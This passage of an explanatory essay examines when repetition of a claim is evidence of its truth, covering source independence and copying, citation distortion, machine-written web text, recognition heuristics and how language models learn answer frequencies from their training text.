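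The share can also differ between the two answers. If 90% of the people who are wrong about the capital would say Istanbul, but only 10% of those who are wrong would say Ankara if Istanbul were the capital, then a mention of Ankara multiplies Ankara's odds by 6.7. A mention of Istanbul multiplies Istanbul's odds by 0.74, so it counts slightly against Istanbul. An answer that hardly anyone would give by mistake is good evidence even when few people give it.

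A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *m* is always 1, and sources must be right more than half the time for a majority to be evidence that its answer is true. The argument that there is one truth but many falsehoods therefore helps with questions about birthplaces and dates, but not with whether a drug works.

### Copies of one original

Multiplying the factors also requires independent sources, whose errors have no common origin. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. According to *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations*, his point is that justification means appealing to something independent. A second copy can rule out a printing fault in the first, so it is some evidence of what the newspaper reported, but no evidence that the report was true.

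If ten independent pages name Lyon and none names Dijon, the odds for Lyon are 6 to the power of 10, or about 60 million to 1. Suppose instead that eight of the ten writers copied a ninth without checking, and the tenth looked up the birthplace separately. Once the ninth had written Lyon, the eight would repeat it wherever the chemist was born, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1. That leaves two independent mentions and odds of 36 to 1.

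Copies can even make the less likely answer look more likely. If three independent pages name Dijon, Lyon leads by ten pages to three, and the odds appear to favor it by about 280,000 to 1. After the reader discounts the copies, Dijon leads by three to two and is six times as likely as Lyon. One person can create the same false lead on purpose by posting a claim under several names.

Readers seldom know who copied whom, but even a slight suspicion of copying greatly weakens the evidence from repetition. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that all ten pages come from one original, and that they are otherwise independent. If Lyon is right, ten independent pages of this quality would all name it only about once in 10,000 cases, while ten copies of one page would all name it 40% of the time. Unanimity is therefore strong evidence of copying, and the odds for Lyon are about 6.2 to 1,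 hardly better than for one page.

Unanimity is less suspicious when the sources are more accurate. If each page is right 90% of the time, ten independent pages will all name the right town in about a third of cases, and the same 1% suspicion leaves odds of about 3,200 to 1. Those odds are still very far below what the formula would give for ten independent pages that accurate.

### Does a dependent believer add anything?

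Philosophers who study disagreement have debated a similar problem. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly considers two people who are about equally reliable and have the same evidence, but disagree about, say, whether an accused person is guilty. Kelly warns that, in counting how many other people take each side, "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Barnett quotes this passage in *Belief Dependence*, along with Elga's view that it is "completely uncontroversial" that a further opinion should move a person only to the extent that she counts it as independent of those she has already considered.

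Barnett illustrates the principle with a student who cheats on a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad sit nearby and are about equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the other. The student should go with Beth and Chad's answer. But if he saw Chad copy from Beth, he has no reason to prefer their answer to Anna's.

Jennifer Lackey rejected the principle in 2013. As Barnett explains her argument, the story leaves out how Chad came to copy. He may have checked Beth's answer first, and a checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. Or he may only have considered whether Beth was good at logic, in which case his copying is some evidence that she is. Lackey calls both cases autonomous dependence, and in each, Chad's answer adds some evidence.

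If Chad copied blindly, Lackey agrees that his answer is worth nothing. But she attributes this to his irrationality, since he would have copied a hopeless student just as readily. Lackey defines epistemic peers as equals in evidence and reasoning, so Chad isn't Beth's peer, and a principle about peers doesn't apply to him.

Barnett replies that people's judgments can depend completely on each other without anyone being irrational. In his example, Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people tell it from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female, and everyone else judges it to be male. An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, despite the millions on one side.

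The millions in this story agree because they all use the same method, not because they copied one another. When the method fails for a particular chicken, they all get it wrong. Barnett concludes that one opinion depends completely on another if learning the second lets one predict the first with certainty. This fits the calculation for the ten web pages, where a mention that was bound to appear whichever town was right had a likelihood ratio of 1.

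Lackey is nevertheless right that careful copying can add evidence. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* criticises both sides of a neighbouring debate, about whether disagreement should lead to scepticism, for not offering numbers on how much. In the Lyon example, a writer might copy the original 80% of the time and look up the answer independently the other 20%. When the original gives Lyon as the answer, this writer does too with probability 0.88 if Lyon is correct and about 0.81 if Dijon is, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.08. Eight such writers together multiply the odds by about 1.9, while one fully independent writer multiplies them by 6.

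People can also add evidence for a claim by being selective about what they pass on. Alvin Goldman, whose reliabilism underlies the defence of believing familiar statements, argued that a novice should not decide between disagreeing experts by counting how many are on each side. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman relied on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not always true. Coady argues that this also matters for rumours.

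Such a principle can fail if people repeat only the rumours they find credible. If a listener passes on 60% of true rumours and 40% of false ones, each retelling multiplies the odds that a rumour is true by 1.5, even though every version has the same origin. But falsehoods spread more readily than truths in the Twitter study that Brashier and Marsh cite, and at the rates in that study, a retweet would cut the odds that a claim is true by about 40%.

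### Finding copies by their mistakes

Dong and colleagues try to detect copying from the answers alone by looking for shared mistakes. Two independent pages that are each right 40% of the time will name the same wrong town in 4% of cases. If one copies the other 80% of the time, the figure rises to 49%. Copying therefore makes a shared mistake about 12 times as likely, but a shared right answer only about twice as likely.

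Recognising the mistakes requires knowing the right answers, but finding those answers requires knowing who copied whom. The method starts by treating all sources as equally accurate, then repeatedly re-estimates the copying, the answers and each source's accuracy until the results settle.

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of discounting copied information, using author lists for 1,263 computer-science books from 877 online bookstores. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the names on the covers. Choosing the most common list gave the right answer for 71 books. Giving more weight to accurate stores raised this to 79, while discounting copies instead raised it to 83. Doing both got 87 right, and also allowing for similar spellings got 89.

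Being widely copied was no sign of quality. Ten stores each seemed to have more than ten copiers, and a vote among those ten alone gave the right authors for only 58% of the books. Four of the ten listed more than 500 books, and three of those four had an estimated accuracy of about 55%.

The method assumes that errors are spread evenly across the possible wrong answers, which is doubtful even for bookstores. Most of the mistakes in the simple vote were missing authors, and two shops could easily drop the last name from a long list without copying each other. When there is one obvious mistake, a shared error doesn't show whether one shop copied the other or both made it independently, but in either case the second mention adds little evidence.

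### How citations turned a guess into a fact

Scientific papers usually cite sources for their claims, so one can trace the copying directly. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, did this for one medical belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

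Only ten of the papers he examined reported their own data on the claim. Four supported it, all from the same laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which studied 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

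Later writers mostly ignored the unfavourable results. Of 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. The laboratory behind those four also produced two of the unfavourable papers. Other researchers neglected those two as well, so they seem to have chosen which papers to cite by result rather than reputation.

Review articles then multiplied the effect. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers in which each paper cites the next. By 2007 there were 220,553 paths supporting the claim and 28 critical of it. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths, though none contained new data. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold while supportive paths grew 777-fold.

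Some claims also changed as writers passed them on. One paper proposed that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it as having stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for this timing, nine were to papers that didn't mention it. In another case, researchers had found no amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation, and those citations led to 7,848 supportive paths.

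A count of papers would therefore give overwhelming support to a claim that rested on one laboratory's data, with three other laboratories against it. Because the claim is either true or false, papers that get it wrong also agree with each other. Greenberg's figures show that more than 200 publications can contain very few independent observations. He studied a single belief, which he chose partly because of its importance to patients, so the figures don't show how common such distortion is.

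Citations can also hide copying. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* is about authors who learn about a paper from a second paper but cite only the original. Their citation makes it look as if they read the original themselves, but they may have repeated a mistake the second paper made in describing it.

### News from one agency

Newspapers openly copy text from news agencies because they pay for it. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, measured the effect of this copying in 104,761 Danish articles from 2022. They turned each article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared articles on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.838, on a scale where 1 means identical. When they removed articles that relied on the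 national agency, Ritzau, the average fell to 0.762. About half of the difference came from topics that newspapers covered mainly through agency copy.

Ten newspapers that print the same Ritzau story provide only one report of the event, as do ten web pages copied from one original. Because the wording is shared, a reader or a program that removes duplicates from a training corpus may at least be able to detect the copying.

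Rewriting by language models makes it harder to tell whether two reports are independent. Johansen and Baumann simulated a news market where models replaced some of the articles with rewritten versions of others. When a model rewrote single articles in the original Danish market, coverage usually became more varied, because the new versions differed from the agency text. But a rewritten article has no more evidence behind it than the original, so different wording is poor evidence that two reports are independent. The rewritten article may also contain less information. In a direct comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 left out the names of people, places and organisations more than twice as often as human journalists who had adapted the same material.

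### How much of the web is machine-written?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026, 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors made by AI-text detectors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

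*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used the same archive and had one detector in common. But Bestvater and colleagues looked for substantial AI writing or editing, and they report the share of pages the detector flagged without correcting for those it missed. Their figure is over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

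AI-generated text is more common on new pages because much of the web predates the technology. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

AI text is less common on prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them and how important the linking sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% in the bottom group, which is mostly small businesses and personal sites. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI text on about 10% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A training corpus weighted towards well-linked or official sites would contain a smaller share of AI text than the web as a whole.

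### Does machine-written text repeat existing claims?

The evidence on whether AI-written websites repeat one another's claims is indirect. Dolezal and colleagues found that these sites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other websites were. But the similarity scores were 0.070 for AI-written sites and 0.053 for the others, so two randomly chosen AI-written sites still had little in common. A shared tone or a narrower range of subjects could also explain the difference. Similarity scores don't compare individual claims, so researchers would have to extract and match those claims to measure repetition.

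Dolezal and colleagues also checked whether false statements became more common in months with more AI text, and found no significant relation. With only 33 monthly samples, they could have missed a modest effect. Even if AI text is as accurate as other text, it may add no evidence, just as an accurate copy of an encyclopedia article adds no evidence for the article's claims.

The chicken example is a better guide to how much evidence machine-written pages provide. If a thousand people ask the same model where the chemist was born and publish its answer, they are like the millions who all judge by the strut. The first page may be useful to a reader who has not seen the model's training text, because the answer partly summarises it. The other 999 are better evidence of how the model answers than of where the chemist was born. Using several models helps only to the extent that they learned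 from different text or make different mistakes.

A machine-written page can still add new evidence. A person may have corrected the draft against a parish register, or the program may have searched an archive that no earlier writer had used. These pages resemble Lackey's careful copyists, and their value depends on how thoroughly they were checked. Published figures for the share of text written by AI don't separate these pages from ones that nobody checked.

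Unchecked pages also affect later counts. Suppose people have written 76 pages about the chemist, 40 naming Lyon and 36 naming Dijon. A model trained on them gives its most probable answer, Lyon, and its users publish 24 more pages that it wrote, all naming Lyon. Now 24% of the pages are machine-written, and the count is 64 to 36. Lyon's lead has grown from 4 pages to 28 although nobody has checked another record, and a later model trained on all 100 pages would be more likely to answer Lyon.

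## In which subjects has frequency been found to track the facts?

How well repetition indicates truth depends on what writers choose to mention and how often they are wrong, so researchers have to measure it separately for each subject. Psychologists have mostly studied questions of size and rank, such as which of two cities has more people or which of two tennis players will win. Computer scientists have tested truth more directly by checking how often the most common answer on the web is correct.

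### The recognition heuristic

In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio had the larger population. About two-thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. (San Antonio has since overtaken it.) All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio.

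Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain the result by the recognition heuristic, a rule by which people who recognise only one of two things infer that it ranks higher on whatever they are asked about, such as size or wealth. The Americans couldn't use the rule because they had heard of both cities. This is weak evidence, since the group was tiny and the Germans who knew both cities couldn't use the rule either. But the BBC got a similar result in 2009 when it asked radio listeners whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger. *The recognition heuristic* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 2011) reports that 82% of listeners in London correctly chose Detroit, compared with 65% in New York.

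The rule works only if people tend to have heard of the larger things. *Recognition validity* measures this as

R ÷ (R + W)

where R is the number of pairs in which the recognised item has the higher value and W is the number in which it has the lower one. Pairs in which a person recognises both items or neither don't count. Suppose a woman has heard of the largest, second largest and fourth largest of five cities. Six pairs contain one city she knows and one she doesn't. The rule gets five of them right and fails only when it compares the fourth largest city with the third, so her recognition validity is 5/6, or 0.83.

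This measure avoids the problem with Reber and Unkelbach's calculation, in which fluency did no better than the base rate. One city in each pair is larger, so each city starts with a 50% chance of being the larger one, and any validity above 0.5 means that recognition is informative. A validity of 0.83 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 5.

### How a city's size reaches a reader's memory

Most people don't learn city populations, but they are more likely to recognize the names of large cities. Goldstein and Gigerenzer proposed that this is because newspapers write more about large cities and readers remember the names. To test this, they counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles between 1985 and 1997 that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked 67 Chicago residents which cities they had heard of. They made the same comparison for large American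 cities, using the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and 30 students in Salzburg.

| Correlation between | German cities, *Chicago Tribune* | American cities, *Die Zeit* |
|---|---|---|
| Population and number of articles | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Number of articles and share of people who recognise the city | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Population and share of people who recognise the city | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Recognition followed newspaper coverage more closely than it followed population. Essen, Dortmund and San Jose are large cities that got little coverage, and correspondingly few people had heard of them. If population affected recognition only through newspapers and the relations were linear, the correlation between population and recognition would equal the correlation between population and coverage multiplied by the correlation between coverage and recognition. That product is 0.55 for the German cities and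 0.62 for the American ones. The measured correlations are only slightly higher, so newspaper coverage could account for most of the relation between population and recognition.

The search for Berlin counted co-occurrences, finding 3,484 articles that contained both "Berlin" and "Germany". An article about a film festival in Berlin counted as much as one about the city's population, and very few of the articles can have compared Berlin's size with another city's. The number of mentions can therefore be a good cue to a fact that hardly any of the texts state.

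Exposure unrelated to the facts can easily make familiarity a less reliable cue. Goldstein and Gigerenzer had 16 Munich residents judge pairs of American cities once a week for four weeks. On questions repeated from the first week, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 71.3%, apparently because names they had met only in the experiment had started to seem familiar. With so few participants, this drop is barely distinguishable from chance. But when they had to choose between a city they knew only from the earlier tests and one that was new to them, they chose the first 74% of the time.

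### Cities, sports and diseases

Researchers have since measured recognition validity in many subjects. The table gives some of Goldstein and Gigerenzer's results from 20 Berlin residents. It also includes later results from the two reviews of this research in *The recognition heuristic*, one by Gigerenzer and Goldstein and the other by Pachur, Todd and colleagues (2011).

| What people compared | Fact to be judged | Recognition validity |
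|---|---|---|
| Ten largest Indian cities | Population | 0.95 |
| Swiss cities | Population | 0.86 |
| Ten highest mountains | Height | 0.85 |
| North American ice hockey players | Career points | 0.85 |
| Players at Wimbledon in 2003 | Winner of the match | 0.73 |
| National teams at football's Euro 2004 | Winner of the match | 0.71 |
| Ten largest US banks | Size | 0.68 |
| Ten largest seas | Size | 0.64 |
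| Infectious diseases | Number of cases | about 0.60 |
| Swiss cities | Distance from the middle of Switzerland | 0.51 |

Sport is a harder test than geography because players' form changes faster than geography does, and former champions stay famous. In the Wimbledon study, recognition correctly predicted 73% of the matches in which a German amateur player had heard of only one competitor. Choosing the competitor whom more of the amateurs had heard of predicted 72% of matches, compared with 66% and 68% for the two official rankings and 69% for the tournament's seedings. Recognition was also a useful cue in football, but it did worse than the rankings. It correctly predicted 71% of the Euro 2004 matches, compared with 85% for the official world rankings and 89% for rankings based on the teams' earlier results.

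How well frequency tracks the facts depends heavily on the question. For Swiss cities, the same people's memories of the same names had a likelihood ratio of about 6 for population but almost exactly 1 for distance, because journalists write more about large cities but have no reason to write more about central ones.

Having heard of a disease is a poor guide to how common it is. Journalists write about common diseases because they affect many readers, but also about severe ones because they are frightening, and severe diseases tend to be rare. Pachur and colleagues expect the same for animal populations, because an animal can be well known for being abundant, like the pigeon, or for being rare, like the panda.

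People seem to know roughly where the cue works. They chose the recognised Swiss city in 89% of pairs when asked about population, but in only 54% when asked about distance. Across 43 experiments and conditions, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.57 between recognition validity and how often people followed recognition. People also ignored the cue when they had better information. In a study of diseases, most participants had heard of leprosy and knew it was nearly eradicated, and 85% of the time they judged a disease they had never heard of to be more common.

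Within a single subject, however, the people whose recognition was most accurate did not rely on it more than others did. People may know that fame is a better guide to a city's size than to its location without knowing how good a guide their own recognition is.

### When both names are familiar

Recognition is all or nothing, so it can't help someone who has heard of both cities. But she might recognise one name faster, perhaps because she has come across it more often. The fluency heuristic is to choose the city whose name is recognised faster. This is closer than simple recognition to the feeling of ease behind the illusory truth effect, although the ease here comes from retrieving a name, not from reading a statement.

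Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues, in *Fluency Heuristic* (2008), measured how good a cue recognition speed is. They showed names to 160 students in Basel and timed how long each student took to say whether they had heard of each one. Fluency validity is the proportion of pairs in which the name recognised faster has the higher value. It counts only pairs where the student recognised both names and the times differed by at least a tenth of a second, since people can hardly notice smaller differences.

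| Names | Ranked by | Average share recognised | Fluency validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 US cities | Population | 53% | 0.66 |
| 100 German companies | Revenue | 47% | 0.58 |
| 106 music artists | Record sales in the US | 68% | 0.58 |
| 50 athletes | Wealth | 26% | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| 100 billionaires | Wealth | 11% | 0.58 to 0.66 |

All five values are above chance, but none is high. A validity of 0.58 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.4, and 0.66 to 1.9. In a second experiment with 120 students, speed was most accurate when the differences were large. For cities, it was right in 71% of pairs with larger differences and 55% of those with smaller ones.

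Recognition was a better cue than speed in every subject. In the second experiment, recognition's validity was 0.82 for cities and 0.69 for companies, but only 0.56 for music artists. Hertwig and colleagues attribute its advantage over speed to the wider range of names it compares. Recognition separates names a person has met often enough to remember from names they have not, while speed only ranks the names they remember, which are more alike.

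The amount of text matters too. Hertwig and colleagues counted each name in a large archive of German books and newspapers, and half of the billionaires appeared about once or not at all. Counts that low can hardly rank a hundred people by wealth. The problem with the music artists was different. They were ranked by American sales since 1958, but the students grew up with European radio and newspapers, which probably made other artists famous.

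### Do people use this cue?

Hertwig and colleagues asked 80 students in Berlin to choose the larger city, the company with more revenue or the artist with more sales. The students picked the name they recognised faster in 74%, 63% and 68% of the pairs, but these figures overstate how much they relied on speed. Even an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the name that comes first in the alphabet, would match about half of their choices. A rule that is often right would match more, because people who know something about the subject will often pick the right answer too. Hertwig and colleagues estimated that coincidence would produce matches in 59%, 53% and 52% of the pairs, so the students chose the faster name 10 to 16 percentage points more often than coincidence would explain.

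Pohl, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016), in *The limited use of the fluency heuristic*, used a statistical model to separate choices based on speed alone from choices based on other knowledge. People who go by speed alone will choose the name they recognize faster whether or not it is right, while people who use other knowledge will choose it mainly when it is right. The model estimates how often people relied on speed alone by comparing their choices in pairs where the faster name is right and pairs where it is wrong.

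Pohl and colleagues analyzed 21 sets of data on cities, countries, islands, rivers, films and celebrities, and found that people relied only on how fast they recognized each name in about 20% of the pairs where they could have. This is compatible with people choosing the faster-recognized name much more often than that, because their knowledge can favor the same name. For example, if people use speed alone 20% of the time and otherwise rely on knowledge that is right 65% of the time, and the faster-recognized name is correct in 57% of pairs, they will choose that name about 62% of the time.

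People have good reason to use the cue so rarely. In 18 of the data sets, fluency validity averaged 0.57 and ranged from 0.44 to 0.67, so in some it was worse than guessing. Other knowledge about the same pairs was right 65% of the time on average, and it was more accurate than speed in 16 of the 21 sets. People also seemed to notice when speed was irrelevant. By the model's estimate, they used speed alone in roughly a quarter of pairs when judging which of two celebrities was more successful, but in none when judging which was older, although the model fitted the age judgments poorly.

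These results don't contradict the evidence that repetition affects truth ratings, because that evidence comes mostly from obscure statements. People seem to rely on fluency most when they have no other knowledge. The studies of cities and celebrities suggest that fluency influences people less on subjects they know something about.

### Size is not truth

All the studies so far concern size, rank or success, and none measures whether familiar statements are true. Journalists have more reason to write about a large city, because more people live there and more happens there. Truth has no such direct effect on how often people repeat a statement. A true statement becomes common only if writers can find out the facts, care about getting them right and have a reason to mention them.

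A city's fame can be a good guide to its size but mislead on other questions. For example, Istanbul is more famous than Ankara, but Ankara is Turkey's capital. To test whether frequency tracks the truth, a study has to compare how often the correct answer appears with how often wrong answers to the same question appear.

### The most common answer on the web

In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2012), Li, Dong and colleagues collected share prices and other stock data from 55 websites, and flight times and gates from 38. A reader who always accepted the most common value would have been right for about 91% of the stock data and 86% of the flight data.

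Sites disagreed about stocks and flights even though stock exchanges and airlines publish the facts and other sites only have to pass them on. Some of the disagreement came from definitions. For example, one site might give a flight's departure as the time it left the gate, and another as the time it left the ground. The figure for stocks also needs some caution, because Li and colleagues treated the most common value on five popular financial sites as the correct answer. The figure therefore shows how well a large majority agrees with a smaller and better-informed one. For flights, they took the correct answers from the airlines' own data.

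The majority did worse for the online bookstores described earlier, where it was right for 71 books out of 100. In all three subjects the majority was usually right, but it was wrong too often to rely on when a mistake would matter.

*Web Question Answering* (2002), by Dumais, Banko and colleagues, describes a program that used repetition to answer ordinary questions. It turned a question such as "Who killed Abraham Lincoln?" into search phrases, collected short passages from the results and favoured the name that came up most often. The program did much better with the whole web than with a collection of newspaper articles, even though newspapers are presumably more accurate than the average web page. A larger body of text is more likely to contain a sentence worded like the question, and more likely to repeat the right answer more often than any single wrong one. But test questions of this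 kind mostly have short, settled answers that many people have written down, so the program's success is weak evidence that frequency tracks the facts on disputed subjects.

### Three mentions out of how many?

Some questions have many right answers, so a correct answer doesn't have to be the most frequent one. For example, a program that compiles a list of cities from web pages must decide whether each name it finds is a city. In *A Probabilistic Model of Redundancy in Information Extraction* (2005), Downey, Etzioni and Soderland worked out how repetition should count as evidence in such cases.

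They compare the web to an urn full of labelled balls. Each time the program finds a phrase such as "cities such as Lyon", it draws a ball, reads the label and puts the ball back. Some labels are real cities and others are errors, such as the names of states. In the simplest version, every real city has the same chance *t* of coming up on each draw, and every error has the same smaller chance *f*. If there are *C* real cities and *E* errors, and a name has come up *k* times in *n* draws, the odds that it is a real city are approximately

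(*C* ÷ *E*) × (*t* ÷ *f*)^*k* × e^(−*n*(*t* − *f*))

The first part is the odds before counting, and the second is the likelihood ratio from the repetitions. The third part lowers the odds as the program reads more text, because a real city should have come up more often by then.

Three mentions of a name can be strong evidence for or against its being a real city, depending on the number of draws. Suppose there are 100 real cities and 1,000 possible errors, and half of all draws give a real city. Each city then comes up once in 200 draws on average, and each error once in 2,000. If a name appears three times in the first 200 draws, the probability that it is a city is about 98%. If it appears only three times in 2,000 draws, the probability is about 1%, because a real city would have appeared about ten times.

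An older method, "noisy-or", treats each mention as a separate chance of being right. If half of all mentions are correct, it gives a name mentioned three times an 87.5% probability of being right, however much text the program has read. Downey and colleagues tested noisy-or against their own model on names taken from the web, and their model's probabilities fitted the correct answers far better.

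Cities are not all equally famous, so Downey and colleagues also allow some labels to be much more common than others. This makes a low count weaker evidence, because a name with three mentions in a large body of text might be an error that several people made or a small town. Anyone who uses repetition to judge rare facts faces the same ambiguity.

### How much of what people read is false?

The case for believing familiar statements also depends on what share of statements are true. That share appears to be high in encyclopedias. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to check 42 science articles in Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found about four inaccuracies per article in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*, whose publisher disputed the method. If a typical article makes 100 factual statements, about 96% of Wikipedia's would have been correct, roughly in line with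 the study of cancer information that Reber and Unkelbach cite. This estimate is rough because nobody counted the statements, and the experts counted omissions as well as errors.

News is harder to measure because researchers usually classify publishers instead of claims. Allen, Howland and colleagues estimated in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (2020) that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. News of every kind made up at most 14.2%, so on these figures about 1% of the news came from publishers of fake stories. The estimate leaves out false claims in ordinary newspapers and television programmes, as well as what people hear from friends, and it counts accurate articles from unreliable publishers as fake.

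People differ widely in how much fake news they see. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues found in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019) that 1% of the users they studied accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources. A political story that is familiar to someone in that group could easily be false, even though the share of stories that are true is high for the whole population.

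A high base rate doesn't by itself make repetition informative. The figures for stocks, flights and books are better evidence of whether repetition is informative, because they compare different answers to the same question. But they cover only a few narrow subjects in which every website is trying to give the same piece of information.

### What the favourable subjects have in common

How often something is mentioned is a good guide to its size or rank when people write about it because of that size or rank, as they do with big cities and successful athletes. The cue fails for the location of Swiss cities, because a city's location is not a reason to write about it, and for the number of cases of a disease, because people also write about diseases that are severe. The cue works better for comparing things of one kind. When a researcher mixed large Swiss cities with small but famous ski resorts,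 people chose the familiar name less often. They were right to, because the resorts were famous for skiing rather than for their population.

How writers got their information affects the truth of an answer more than fame does. The most common answer was right most often where anyone could consult an official source and mistakes could take many forms, as with share prices. It was right less often for books, where many shops made the same kind of omission.

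The amount of text also has to suit the question. There must be enough for the right answer to appear repeatedly, which was not the case for most billionaires in the German archive. But as the amount grows, errors start to repeat too, and a count that would have been convincing in a small collection is no longer convincing in a large one. A reader who has met a claim several times therefore needs to know how much else she has read on the subject to judge whether the repetition is good evidence.

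## Do language models answer according to how often something was written?

Training fits a language model's predictions to the proportion of passages that give each answer, so it takes account of how much else the corpus contains on the subject. If every passage names Lyon, the probability being fitted is the same whether there are three passages or 300. But a model may need many examples before its predictions get close to that probability, so the number of mentions matters too.

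### From a proportion to a probability

Suppose 100 passages in a corpus lead up to the birthplace of the nineteenth-century chemist, with 70 continuing "Lyon" and 30 "Dijon". Call the model's probability for Lyon *q*. Each time the next word is "Lyon", training raises the model's score for that word in proportion to 1 − *q*, which is how far the probability is below 1. Each time the next word is "Dijon", training lowers the score for "Lyon" in proportion to *q*. These changes cancel when 70(1 − *q*) = 30*q*, so *q* settles at 0.7.

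The average penalty over the 100 passages is lowest at the same value. It is

−[0.7 ln *q* + 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)]

which comes to 0.61 when *q* is 0.7, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 0.76 when it is 0.9. A model that is more confident than the corpus saves a little on the 70 Lyon passages and loses more on the 30 Dijon ones.

The program that runs the model then turns the probabilities into an answer. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, it will answer Lyon about 70% of the time. If it always picks the most likely word, it will answer Lyon every time. It would do the same if the split were 51 to 49, so a user who gets Lyon ten times in a row can't tell whether the corpus was unanimous or nearly evenly split. Many programs do something between these two methods, controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales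 them to add up to 1, so Lyon comes up 84% of the time.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how closely models follow such proportions. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems with both right and wrong solutions. In one version, the wrong solutions all followed from the same false rule. When right and wrong solutions were equally common, the models gave the right one between 44% and 49% of the pair's combined probability. Most of the shortfall from 50% was because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities.

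The models usually favoured the false rule when it was more common. They gave the false solution a higher probability than the right one in 72% of problems when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for example by changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

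Models gave scattered errors somewhat less probability than their frequency would suggest. Krestnikov compared the right solution with every wrong one his error generator could have produced, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the right solution a probability of 50%. A model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave it 59%. When the corpus contained four scattered errors for every right solution, the right one got 36% instead of the expected 20%. Smaller models showed no such advantage on the main corpus, partly because they gave some probability to solutions that never appeared in it.

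The same pattern held in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The right solution's share was 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a single false rule. It fell to between 43% and 45% when one visible digit in the problem determined which of several errors appeared. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had learned the false pattern or had just become less sure of the arithmetic. His models are tiny by current standards, but the results are good evidence that training alone does little to favour truth over an equally common and regular falsehood.

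Scattering the errors also affects which answer is most probable. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most probable solutions, 53% were correct after training with scattered errors and 36% after training with one false rule. A right answer with less than half of the probability can still be the most likely if the wrong answers split the rest, as in the earlier example where 30 of 100 people named Buenos Aires.

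### Effective frequency

Developers select and prepare the text that a model is trained on, so the weight a claim carries in training, its *effective frequency*, can differ greatly from the number of web pages that make it. The table uses invented numbers to show how each step could change the evidence about the chemist's birthplace.

| Stage | Pages for Lyon | Pages for Dijon |
|---|---|---|
| On the web | 1,000 | 200 |
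| After removing duplicates (901 of the Lyon pages have the same text) | 100 | 200 |
| After filtering out pages that seem poor in quality | 40 | 60 |
| After showing one encyclopedia article that names Lyon five times | 44 | 60 |

Five-sixths of the web pages name Lyon, but a model trained on this corpus would be more likely to answer Dijon. Removing duplicates helps because the 901 identical pages provide only one piece of evidence, but reworded copies would still count separately.

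Later fine-tuning doesn't change these counts, but it can change the answer. If developers train the model on responses that express uncertainty, the chatbot could answer that sources disagree about the chemist, even though its original training made "Dijon" the most likely next word.

### Rare facts

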